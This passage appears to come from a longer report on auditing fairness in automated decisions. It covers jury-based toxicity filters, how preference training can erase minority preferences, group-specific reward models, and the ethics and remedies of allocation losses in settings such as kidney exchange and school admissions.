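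Gordon and colleagues built a tool for changing which raters judge a comment. They used 107,620 social media comments, each scored from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic) by five of 17,280 raters. If a score of 1 or more counts as toxic, two raters of the same comment disagreed 35.9 per cent of the time. The program learns from the text of the comments, the identity of each rater, and the groups each rater belongs to, such as race, gender and political affiliation. It can then predict how any of the raters would score a new comment.

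The user specifies a jury of twelve, for instance six women and six men. The program fills the seats with raters drawn at random from those groups, predicts their scores and averages them. It does this for 100 juries and takes the median result.

The average error in predicting an individual's score shows whose judgement an ordinary filter misses:

| Raters | Error of an ordinary classifier | Error of the jury model |
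|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |

The ordinary classifier was worst at predicting Black raters' judgements. A version of the jury model that used only each rater's groups had an error of 0.81, so group membership accounts for less than a third of the overall improvement, and learning about individual raters accounts for the rest.

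Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of Discord and Reddit communities to choose juries for an imaginary platform. The original raters were 74 per cent White. The 16 juries that could be analysed had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the original pool. On average, they reversed 13.6 per cent of the ordinary classifier's decisions. Pairs of raters disagreed more often about the comments whose decisions were reversed (46.4 per cent of the time) than about the others (37.2 per cent).

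The 13.6 per cent probably overstates the effect of changing the judges, because the comparison also changed the model. When the jury model predicted the average score of ten raters who had rated a comment, its error was 0.27, against 0.41 for the ordinary classifier, so some decisions would have flipped even with the original mix of raters. An auditor should run the jury model twice, once with the original mix and once with the new jury, so that only the judges differ, just as coupled runs share their random draws so that only the intervention differs.

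The paper doesn't break the reversals down by direction, author or target. Six of the moderators expected their juries to rate more comments as toxic. If they were right, the change mostly helped the targets of comments and hurt the authors, but the paper doesn't show which authors.

The program can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse a decision. If it predicts a score of 0.6 from men and 2.0 from women, a jury of ten men and two women averages 0.83, below the cut-off of 1, and the comment stays up. With nine men and three women the average is 0.95, and with eight and four it is 1.07, so replacing two men with two women is enough to remove the comment. An auditor could report this number for each disputed removal, because a decision that flips when two jurors are replaced depends much more on the choice of jurors than one that flips only when ten are.

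Whether a comment stays up also depends on how the jury combines its scores. If three of twelve jurors give a comment a 4 and the other nine give it a 0, the average is 1 and the comment comes down. In a majority vote, it would stay up by nine to three. Averaging lets a few people with strong objections prevail, which may be what a platform wants when a comment attacks those people. But it also lets three easily offended jurors take down an author's comment that the other nine would have left up.

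### Members of the same group disagree too

Adding jurors from the targeted group may not produce a clear answer. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied three slurs that some Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women have reclaimed. They asked 21 members of these communities to judge 100 posts for each slur, including whether they would report each post as hate speech. Agreement was low on every question, averaging between 0.06 and 0.21 for the three slurs on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

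Making an assumption about the author's community hardly improved raters' agreement on whether to report the post. Agreement was 0.18 when they assumed that the author belonged to their own community and 0.15 when they assumed an outsider. Interviews with seven of the raters suggested that personal history explained part of the disagreement.

Chance and colleagues also compared the raters' decisions with scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity filter, and found a poor match. For two of the three slurs, the scores were closer to the raters' decisions on outsiders' posts than on insiders' posts. That would disadvantage community members when they use their own reclaimed words. The raters came from networks for AI researchers, and Chance and colleagues do not claim that the results generalise.

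A filter that sees only the text can't tell members from outsiders, whoever trains it. If the same phrase appears in 70 posts between friends and 30 abusive posts, the filter has to treat all 100 alike. Removing them wrongs 70 authors, and leaving them up exposes people to 30 attacks. A new jury can only change which of these results the filter produces. A language model that reads the whole conversation could separate some of the cases, and an auditor can test this by giving the model the same posts with and without their context. But the low agreement among raters who knew the author's group suggests that many posts would still be disputed.

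### How a 60 to 40 split becomes 98 to 2

Preference training usually starts with a model that has already learned to follow instructions. Raters compare pairs of its answers, and the developer fits a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score, using the Bradley-Terry formula. The developer then trains the chat model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The penalty uses a measure called KL divergence, and a number β sets its strength. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the known solution to this problem. If the starting model gives answer y with probability π₀(y) and the answer's reward is r(y), the fully trained model gives it with probability

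π(y) = π₀(y) e^{r(y)/β} / Σ_j π₀(y_j) e^{r(y_j)/β}.

Suppose a question has two answers, a brief one (A) and a detailed one (B), and the starting model gives each half the time. If 60 per cent of raters prefer A, the fitted rewards differ by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41. Training multiplies the odds of A by e^{0.41/β}, or 1.5^{1/β}. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5^{10}, or about 58, so the trained model gives A 98 per cent of the time.

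| Strength of the penalty (β) | Chance of A | Chance of B | Average chance that people get the answer they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 54% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 0.03% | 60% |

If Ben is one of the 40 per cent who prefer detailed answers, his chance of getting one falls from a half to under 2 per cent. The average in the last column rises as his chance falls, so a developer who watched only that number would keep weakening the penalty. Without any penalty, the model would always give A, even if only 51 per cent of raters preferred it. Xiao and colleagues use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case, in which a minority's preferences have almost no effect on the model's answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) repeats the result for training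 without a penalty, and adds that it disproportionately affects groups with few raters in the data.

Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly. Developers often stop early, which leaves the model closer to where it started, and real questions have far more than two possible answers. But Xiao and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which language models often gave the dominant opinion a probability above 99 per cent.

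Training can also disadvantage the majority. If the starting model gives B 99 per cent of the time and β = 0.1, the trained model gives A only 37 per cent of the time, although 60 per cent of raters prefer A. Xiao and colleagues show that the starting model's bias carries over in this way even when the rewards represent the raters perfectly.

They propose a different penalty that favours variety, under which the ideal solution reproduces the raters' split. In their tests, this reduced the mismatch between the model's preferences and the reward model's (0 would be a perfect match) from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller OPT-1.3B. In the example, Ben would get a detailed answer 40 per cent of the time, up from 2 per cent but still less than before training. The average chance of getting a preferred answer would fall from 60 per cent to 52, because the model would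 now often give detailed answers to people who want brief ones.

### What a 60 per cent preference can mean

The 60 per cent might describe two camps who always disagree, or a population in which everyone prefers A on six days out of ten. The reward model learns the same scores from both. In the first case 40 per cent of people lose heavily, and in the second everyone gains slightly. To tell these cases apart, the auditor needs several answers from each rater and a record of who gave which. Training the reward model doesn't require this information, so a developer may not have kept it.

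The split also depends on who the raters are. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that fitting one reward to several groups produces a weighted average of their preferences,

p = Σ_u η_u p_u,

where p_u is the share of group u who prefer A and η_u is the group's share of the ratings. If 70 per cent of a majority and 20 per cent of a minority prefer A, and the minority supplies a fifth of the ratings, p is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60. With β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, the trained model gives A 98 per cent of the time.

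An auditor can then keep the questions and answers fixed and change each group's share of the ratings. With half the ratings from the minority, p is 0.45 and the model gives A only 12 per cent of the time, although nobody's opinion has changed. The tipping point is a minority share of 40 per cent, and a developer who recruits raters from one country or one online marketplace may be far above or below it without knowing.

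Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a model trained on a single reward must serve some groups worse than a model trained for them alone. The minimum shortfall is proportional to ε(1 − η_u), where ε measures how far the group's preferences differ from everyone else's and η_u is the group's share of the ratings. If two groups are equally distinctive, the minimum shortfall is nine times as large for one that supplies 10 per cent of the ratings as for one that supplies 90 per cent. In their demonstration, most simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. The trained model wrote very positive reviews and ignored length.

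### Separate scores for separate groups

One remedy is to fit a separate reward model to each group. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tested this with 60 simulated raters and 971 comparisons. Twenty raters preferred concise answers, twenty preferred detailed ones and twenty preferred technical ones, and each followed their group's preference 80 to 85 per cent of the time. The researchers used a clustering program to sort the raters into three groups without using their group labels, and fitted one reward model per cluster. They measured how often the rewards predicted the choices of raters held back for testing.

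| Group | One reward for everyone | One reward per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| "Minority" | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| "Majority" | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Other "minority" | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Everyone | 46.9% | 67.9% |

Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that averaging favours the majority. The improvement from separate rewards is large, but the evidence about groups is weak. All three groups had the same number of raters, and they don't explain why they call one a majority. The single reward did worse than chance, so it is a poor stand-in for ordinary preference training.

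The gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 percentage points to 9.6. But a quarter of the raters supply only about 240 test comparisons, and three groups of that size would show a gap of about 9 points by chance even if the rewards suited them equally well. Even the original gap isn't clearly larger than chance could produce. The program also needs some of a new rater's choices to assign that person to a cluster, and the paper doesn't say whether the researchers excluded these from the choices it then predicted. The researchers trained only reward models, so nobody knows how a chat model trained on them would have answered each group.

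With several rewards, the developer still has to decide how one chat model should serve everyone. Chakraborty and colleagues' method, MaxMin-RLHF, trains the model to maximise the reward of whichever group is doing worst:

max over π of min over u of { E[r_u] − β × KL(π, π₀) }.

This applies Rawls's idea to groups of raters. In the example of two camps who want opposite answers equally strongly, it gives answers A and B half the time each. Neither camp gains or loses compared with the starting model. It can do better if both camps find a third answer acceptable.

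The method requires identifying the worst-off group, but rewards fitted to different groups, like scores from different surveys, are not directly comparable. The developer has to put the rewards on a common scale first, and an auditor should check whether another reasonable scale would change which group is worst off.

A small group's reward model has few ratings to learn from. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) addresses this by splitting the reward into a part that all groups share and a set of weights for each group. For instance, if everyone likes correct answers, the program can learn to recognise them from everyone's ratings, but it still has to use the small group's own ratings to learn how much that group cares about them.

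They compared the two methods on simulated groups. For film reviews, both the majority and the minority wanted brevity, but the minority also wanted a positive tone. For school mathematics, everyone valued correct answers, but the majority wanted short ones and the minority wanted long, step-by-step explanations. The table shows how well the trained models' answers suited the minority; higher scores are better.

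| Minority share of the data | Film reviews: MaxMin | Film reviews: SharedRep | Mathematics: MaxMin | Mathematics: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | Not tested | Not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True preferences known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

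Sharing helped most when the minority was small, but in mathematics, MaxMin served the minority better once the minority supplied 15 per cent or more of the data. MaxMin's mathematics scores also varied erratically, falling by almost half as the minority's share rose from 1 to 5 per cent, which suggests that chance in training has a large effect.

In a third, preliminary test, on conversations with an assistant, the minority wanted only helpful answers and the majority cared more about harmless ones. This time the majority was the worse-off group. With a minority share of 1 per cent, SharedRep raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017, but the majority's fell from −0.119 to −0.329. Mukherjee and colleagues emphasise that the majority still did slightly better on another measure, the share of answers that beat those from a model trained on the true preferences. By average score, though,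 SharedRep left the majority further behind than MaxMin did, even though it was designed to help the worst-off group.

All these groups are artificial, and the models are small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters. The main comparisons also leave out ordinary training with a single reward, so they can't show how much either method would help a minority compared with normal practice.

### One score with a fairness penalty

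A developer can also keep one reward for everyone but penalise it during training for treating groups differently. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, do this by solving

min over φ, max over λ ≥ 0 of L(φ) + λ·C(φ),

where φ stands for the reward model's parameters and L is the usual measure of its errors. In the simplest version, C measures how much more confidently the model predicts the preferred answer for some groups than for others, beyond an allowed difference. The training raises λ for as long as the difference is too large. Another version makes the comparison separately for pairs that the model ranks correctly and incorrectly. The last compares only people who are alike in some characteristic that may matter, such as age. Choi and colleagues call this last version "counterfactual fairness", but it doesn't ask what would happen if a person's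 group were changed, as Kusner and colleagues' definition does.

They trained on PRISM, a collection of raters' preferences and information about the raters, and tested three small models on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal stereotypes. The table gives the bias score on ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that there isn't enough information. Zero means no bias.

| Model | Original | Equal across groups | Equal for correct and incorrect rankings | Equal among similar people |
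|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

Bias fell in every case, and accuracy changed little for most versions. But the baseline is the original model, not one trained on the same data with an ordinary reward, so some of the improvement may come from the PRISM data itself. Choi and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training with a fair reward produces a chat model at least about as fair as ordinary training would, but this experiment doesn't test that comparison.

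BBQ also measures how a model treats people mentioned in a question, not how well it serves the people who ask. A model could stop stereotyping older people and still give older users answers they dislike. A gap between groups can also close because the better-served group is now served worse. If the reward predicts one group's choices with 80 per cent confidence and another's with 60, lowering the first figure to 60 closes the gap without helping anyone. The auditor should therefore check each group's figure before and after the change, as well as the gap.

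### Which earlier model to compare with

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) show in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* that comparing a chat model with an earlier version can mislead if the auditor picks the wrong stage. They compared nine versions of models with about 7 billion parameters: base models (the earliest stage), versions fine-tuned on example answers, and finished chat models.

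One test used transcripts of a game in which a player describes a secret word and a partner guesses it. The language model had to guess the word from conversations between speakers of US, Nigerian or Indian English. The base model Mistral got about 8 per cent right in every dialect. Fine-tuning on examples raised its accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Fine-tuned version | Indian English | Nigerian English | US English |
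|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +15.2 | +20.3 | +29.3 |
| OpenChat | +20.3 | +27.9 | +36.3 |

The gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1 points. No group lost in absolute terms, so an auditor who counted only losses would miss the gap. Most of it came from training on example answers, before preference training began, and three of the four finished models learned from GPT-4's judgements instead of those of human raters. An auditor who compared only the base and finished models would therefore wrongly blame raters for the gap.

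Bengali-speaking users were disadvantaged, because all four finished models became 0.8 to 12.7 per cent worse at answering questions in Bengali. Ryan and colleagues found only 71 Bengali examples in one of the fine-tuning datasets and none in another. Reading comprehension, by contrast, improved in most of the nine languages they tested.

A biased reward doesn't always produce a biased model either. The reward model behind Starling, one of the four, rated 99.4 per cent of other countries more negatively than the United States, but this bias didn't seem to carry over to the chat model. The auditor therefore has to test the chat model's answers directly. These models date from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but auditors still need to compare one stage at a time.

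To measure how preference training affects users, the auditor can give the same questions to the model from just before training and the one from just after, then show each pair of answers to new raters without saying which model wrote which. Developers who do this usually report only the overall share of raters who prefer the new model. If 60 per cent of a majority and 35 per cent of a minority prefer it, and the minority makes up a fifth of the raters, the overall share is 55 per cent, which looks like a success. With 400 independent judgements from the minority, the 95 per cent interval for their 35 per cent runs from about 30 to 40, which is entirely below 50 and so shows that most of their judgements favour the old model.

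## Deciding whether a loss is acceptable, and what to do about it

A simulation can show that Ben lost his place because of the learned weights, but not whether he should have kept it. When places are scarce, every rule leaves someone out, so a loss alone does not count against the weights. Someone has to judge why the loss happened, whether other people's gains justify it, and what would have to be given up to avoid it.

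### Intended and unintended losses

An *intended loss* follows from a value that people endorsed. The kidney survey's respondents gave the lowest rank to 70-year-old heavy drinkers who had had cancer, so lower match rates for these patients are roughly what the respondents asked for. An *unintended loss* affects people because of a trait that nobody chose to count against them. For example, the 2023 lung score reduced transplants for type O patients.

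To tell the two apart, the auditor can return one weight at a time to its baseline value and rerun the simulation. Suppose older people in the countryside lose 20 places, and regain 16 of them when the weight on distance is reset. The auditor can then show the raters this result and ask whether they still want distance to count as much, since they may have wanted shorter journeys without wanting older rural people to lose places.

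An intended loss can still be unjust, because raters may share a prejudice, and an unintended loss can be acceptable if the gain is much larger. Knowing whether a loss was intended mainly helps the organisation decide what to do next. If it was intended, the organisation has to defend the value or drop it. If it wasn't, the organisation can look for a way to serve the same value without the side effect.

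The line blurs when an endorsed trait is correlated with a protected one, such as sex. Many people would accept that a kidney exchange finds fewer matches for highly sensitised patients, because few kidneys suit them. But women who have given birth are more likely to be highly sensitised, as Zhang, Dai and Li (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Kidney Exchange and Kidney Paired Donation*, point out. Here is an invented pool with 100 matches:

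| | Highly sensitised | Others | Overall match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 women | 8 of 40 matched | 36 of 60 matched | 44% |
| 100 men | 2 of 10 matched | 54 of 90 matched | 56% |

Women and men with the same level of sensitisation have the same chance of a match (20 or 60 per cent), but women do worse overall because a larger share of them are highly sensitised. The exchange could close the gap by matching six more highly sensitised women and six fewer men who are not highly sensitised. Highly sensitised women would then have a 35 per cent chance, while highly sensitised men would still have a 20 per cent chance. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues compare the sexes only within each level of sensitisation.

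The original pool is fair by that standard, but using that standard means accepting that highly sensitised patients should have a lower chance, which is the value in dispute. If the exchange raised these patients' match rate to 40 per cent for both sexes and kept the total at 100, the gap between women and men would fall from 12 points to 4. An auditor should therefore report the gap both overall and within each level of sensitisation.

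### Four tests of a loss

Suppose a service has four places and eight applicants. The four applicants in town would gain 10, 9, 8 and 6 years of good health from a place, and the four in the countryside would gain 7, 5, 4 and 2.

| Rule | Years gained in town | Years gained in the countryside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 9, 6 | 5, 4 | 24 |
| Learned weights | 10, 9, 8 | 7 | 34 |
| Learned weights, with at least two places for the countryside | 10, 9 | 7, 5 | 31 |

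The last two rules assign only one place differently. It goes either to Fay, who lives in town and would gain 8 years, or to Gus, who lives in the countryside and would gain 5.

**Total benefit.** Fay gets the place under this test, because 34 years of health is more than 31. A year of health counts equally whoever receives it, and anyone who rejects the test has to explain why three years are worth giving up. However, the test ignores how benefits are distributed and depends on measuring them accurately. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes medical systems that treat past spending on care as a sign of illness, and so underestimate the needs of people who had less access to care. If the same error hid four of the years Gus would gain, his true gain would be 9 years, and he would get the place under this test.

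**Priority to the worst off.** In *Equality and Priority*, Parfit (1997) discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a family with one healthy child and one who has a painful disability. The family could live in a city, where the second child could get treatment, or in a suburb, where the first would flourish. The children's levels of well-being would be 20 and 10 in the city, and 25 and 9 in the suburb. Total well-being would be higher in the suburb. On what Parfit calls the Priority View, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so the city is better if the second child's gain of one unit there matters more than the first child's gain of five in the suburb.

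A large enough benefit to someone better off can still outweigh this priority. Deciding how much extra weight the worse off should get is hard, and Parfit accepts that there may be no precise answer. An auditor can still report the break-even point. If Gus is worse off than Fay, he should get the place when each of his years counts more than 1.6 times as much as one of hers.

**No group below the baseline.** Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, write this test for image classifiers as

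E[R(h) | A = a] ≤ E[R(h₀) | A = a] for every group a,

where R measures a model's errors, h is the new model and h₀ the baseline. In the example, the countryside gains 9 years under the old rule, 7 under the learned weights and 12 with two guaranteed places. The town gains 15, 27 and 19. The learned weights therefore fail the test, but pass once the countryside has its guarantee. Even then, two people lose places they had under the old rule: the town applicant who would gain 6 years and the countryside applicant who would gain 4.

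The main objection is that the test can preserve past injustice. If one group held 70 of 100 places and another held 30, any rule that gives the second group 31 takes a place from the first and so fails the test, even if the old split came from discrimination. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of American college sport, where men's programmes have historically received much more money. Most colleges could not afford to fund every team at that level, so fairer funding means less for some men's teams. The test is more reasonable for errors than for places, since a classifier can improve for one group without getting worse for another. When a rule for allocating places fails the test, it is better to require an explanation than to reject the rule automatically.

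**Reasons the losers could accept.** This test comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who held that an act is wrong if any principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that the test compares individual complaints one at a time, so many small complaints cannot add up to outweigh one large one. Gus would lose 5 years if Fay got the place, and Fay would lose 8 if Gus got it, so on size alone his complaint is weaker.

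But Gus can also object to how the rule excluded him. Someone who loses out because of race has a complaint that someone who loses a lottery does not, even if the burden is identical. If the weights ranked Gus low because of a postcode that stands in for race, he could reasonably reject them. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) develops a formal version of this reasoning, in which valid objections must be personal (about what happens to the objector), individual (from one person at a time) and generic (applicable to anyone in the same position).

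This test is appealing because it requires an answer addressed to each displaced person. Its weakness is that it does not add up benefits across people. Parfit objects that it would favor giving one person 40 more years of life over giving her and a million others five more years each. Some of Scanlon's defenders accept such results, while others use the number of people affected to break ties between equally strong complaints.

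### Equality that helps nobody

A gap between groups can close because one group becomes worse off and no one becomes better off, as can also happen with a fairness penalty on a reward model. Philosophers call this levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a system that predicts cancer risk but misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developers can improve it by labelling more Black patients high-risk, though this causes some false alarms. If a gap remains, they can close it by relabelling some white patients low-risk. The system then misses more cancers among white patients, and no Black patient benefits.

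When the researchers ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, both toolkits narrowed the gap partly by worsening results for the group that had been doing better. This is often the way to reach equality with the smallest loss of accuracy, because changing a model's lowest-confidence predictions in both groups reduces accuracy only slightly.

If inequality is bad in itself, blinding everyone who can see would be in one way an improvement. Parfit considers this levelling down objection forceful but not decisive. Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist it. He accepts the implication but does not think we should blind anybody, because equality is not all that matters.

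An auditor should check whether each loss benefits someone else, but doesn't have to settle the dispute. Fay's loss gives Gus a place, whereas the white patients' missed cancers help no one. A loss that helps no one may still be acceptable if it is temporary and puts pressure on others to change. For example, Benton County, Oregon, suspended all marriage licences while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry. By contrast, the city of Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than desegregate them.

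### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Where it works best | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Change a weight | One consideration causes most of the loss | It moves everyone in the ranking, as when the type O repair cost type A patients transplants |
| Add a floor for a group | The group is easy to define and its loss is large | It reduces total benefit and displaces people outside the group |
| Use the weights only to break ties | The service has a goal that must come first, such as the number of transplants | The people in the ties bear the whole loss |
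| Personalise | One person's choice leaves others' options alone, as with the length of a chat model's answers | It needs data on each person, and in a feed it doesn't protect authors |
| Withdraw the system | No repair is good enough, or the organisation needs time to find one | It brings back the old rule's losers |

In the example, withdrawing the learned weights would move three places from people who would gain 10, 8 and 7 years to people who would gain 6, 5 and 4.

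A *floor* guarantees a group a minimum number of places. In a kidney exchange, it adds one condition to the optimisation:

Σ_{v in H} Σ_{c containing v} x_c ≥ α.

Here H is the set of pairs with a highly sensitised patient, x_c is again 1 for each cycle the exchange carries out, and α is the smallest number of these pairs it must match. The cost is the drop in total benefit, which researchers call the *price of fairness* when they express it as a share of the best possible total. For the eight applicants:

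| Places guaranteed to the countryside | Years gained by those served | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 10, 9, 8, 7 | 34 | 0% |
| 2 | 10, 9, 7, 5 | 31 | 9% |
| 3 | 10, 7, 5, 4 | 26 | 24% |
| 4 | 7, 5, 4, 2 | 18 | 47% |

The second guaranteed place lowers the total by 3 years, the third by 5 and the fourth by 8, because each one replaces a stronger candidate with a weaker one. With four guaranteed places, the total is lower than under the old rule.

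The share of the total benefit lost by making a system fairer varies greatly between settings, so an organisation has to calculate it from its own data. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their model of very large kidney pools, giving priority to one protected group among patients with the same blood types and sensitisation reduces the total benefit by a negligible share. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) constructs cases in which the loss is very large even though the two populations barely differ. For kidneys, *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (2025) describes methods that favour hard-to-match patients while limiting the loss of transplants.

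*Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) notes that adding places can be easier than taking them from people who already have them. Suppose the service funds a fifth place and reserves it for the countryside. If the countryside applicant who would gain 7 years takes an ordinary place, the reserved place goes to Gus. If that applicant takes the reserved place, the ordinary place goes to the town applicant who would gain 6 years, and the countryside still has only one place. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) warns that reserves can have unintended effects when designers don't settle which kind of place goes to people who qualify for both.

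Chile reserves some school places for disadvantaged pupils and, at certain academic schools, some for high achievers. *Overlapping Reserves without a Common Priority* (Doğan, Imamura and Yenmez, 2026) examines 127 cases in which a programme had both reserves in a given year. In 25 of them, the system could have filled more reserved places than it did, 285 in total. Considering the reserves in the opposite order, which the law allows, would have raised the shortfall to 962. The harm was smaller than 285 suggests, because most of the shortfall came from which type of place the system assigned to pupils it admitted anyway.

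A floor doesn't have to leave places empty. *Do Black and Indigenous Communities Receive their Fair Share of Vaccines* (2020) calculates that, under the 2018 US guidelines, disadvantaged neighbourhoods would receive less than 30 per cent of vaccines while supply was below 26 million. It proposes reserving some vaccines for those neighbourhoods and, once everyone there has one, giving any left in the reserve to other people in the usual order.

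The auditor has to rerun the audit after any remedy. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) shows that a fairness rule in lending can leave the disadvantaged group worse off if the regulator misjudges what benefits borrowers.

### Who commissions, checks and contests the audit

The organisation that runs a system often has an interest in a favourable audit. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026), an April workshop paper, proposes three conditions for simulations that use language models as stand-ins for people: policymakers should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results, simulate people without their participation, or use a simulation without accountability.

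The official record should name who commissioned the simulation, who chose its scenarios and who validated it. Whoever commissioned it should not control the validation. People affected by the simulation need a formal way to contest both it and its use. These accountability rules make sense for any audit, including a replay that models nobody's behaviour, because someone still chose the baseline, the outcomes and the groups.

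Affected communities have to be involved before anyone builds the model. Asking patients to comment on finished results is too late if the simulation never measured what matters to them. Luo and colleagues want these communities to help choose the scenarios, outcomes and assumptions, and then to check the results against their experience.

Luo and colleagues go too far in treating every mismatch between a simulation and a community's reports as a failure of the model. People often can't see why they lost a place, or that they would have had one under another rule. A mismatch is a good reason to investigate, but either the simulation or the reports could be wrong. Luo and colleagues would also leave a marginalised group out of a simulation if nobody can validate it for that group, and state the omission prominently. This prevents false confidence but leaves the group with no estimate of its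 losses, so data on real outcomes after launch are especially important for that group.

Outsiders can check a system thoroughly if the organisation publishes enough. Doğan and colleagues rebuilt Chile's school admissions from public data and reproduced all 3,795,168 published assignments exactly. The right to contest an audit is of little use to people who don't know they lost. When a replay identifies Ben as displaced, the organisation can tell him so, explain why, and say where to object.

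### What the published audit should contain

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Responsibility | The decision the audit informs; who commissioned, built and checked it; whom it consulted; who answers objections |
| Rules | The value weights, the scale of each input and any exclusions; the version and dates of each baseline |
| Simulation | Code and data, or enough detail for an outsider to rerun it; how well it fits each group; what it leaves out |
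| Results | Gains, losses and people displaced in every group tested, including unresolved ones |
| Causes | Which weight produced each loss, and any evidence that people endorsed it knowing the effect |
| Judgement | The test of acceptability, who chose it, and whether another test would reverse the verdict |
| Remedies | The options considered, their cost in total benefit, and who would lose under each |
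| Forecasts | The expected result for each group after launch, and the limits beyond which the organisation will reopen the decision |

Luo and colleagues also want developers to say who should interpret the results, and to keep updating the report with how people have used the simulation and where it succeeded or failed.

### What would show that the audit was wrong

When the organisation saves its forecasts before launch, it should also set the limits beyond which it will reopen the decision. Suppose the audit predicts that older people in the countryside will get 30 places for every 100 applicants. If each applicant's result is independent of the others, and the audit tests each of ten groups at the strict 0.005 level, then 18 to 42 places among 100 applicants is compatible with the forecast. A count outside that range means something is wrong with the model or has changed since the audit.

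| Measurement after launch | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Places by group | The count falls outside the forecast range |
| Condition of people when they get a place | One group is sicker or in greater need than the audit predicted |
| Decisions that depart from the ranking | Staff skip one group more often than the simulation assumed |
| Applications by group | Fewer members of one group apply |
| Deaths and other outcomes among people without a place | One group does worse than the audit predicted |

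A warning sign may only mean that the applicants changed. If rerunning the saved simulator with the real applicants doesn't reproduce the real results, the auditor has to find the fault and recalculate the losses.

These measurements test the forecast for the new rule but not for the baseline, which is no longer running. A lottery for a few places near the cut-off would also help, if the organisation follows both the people who get in and those who miss out.
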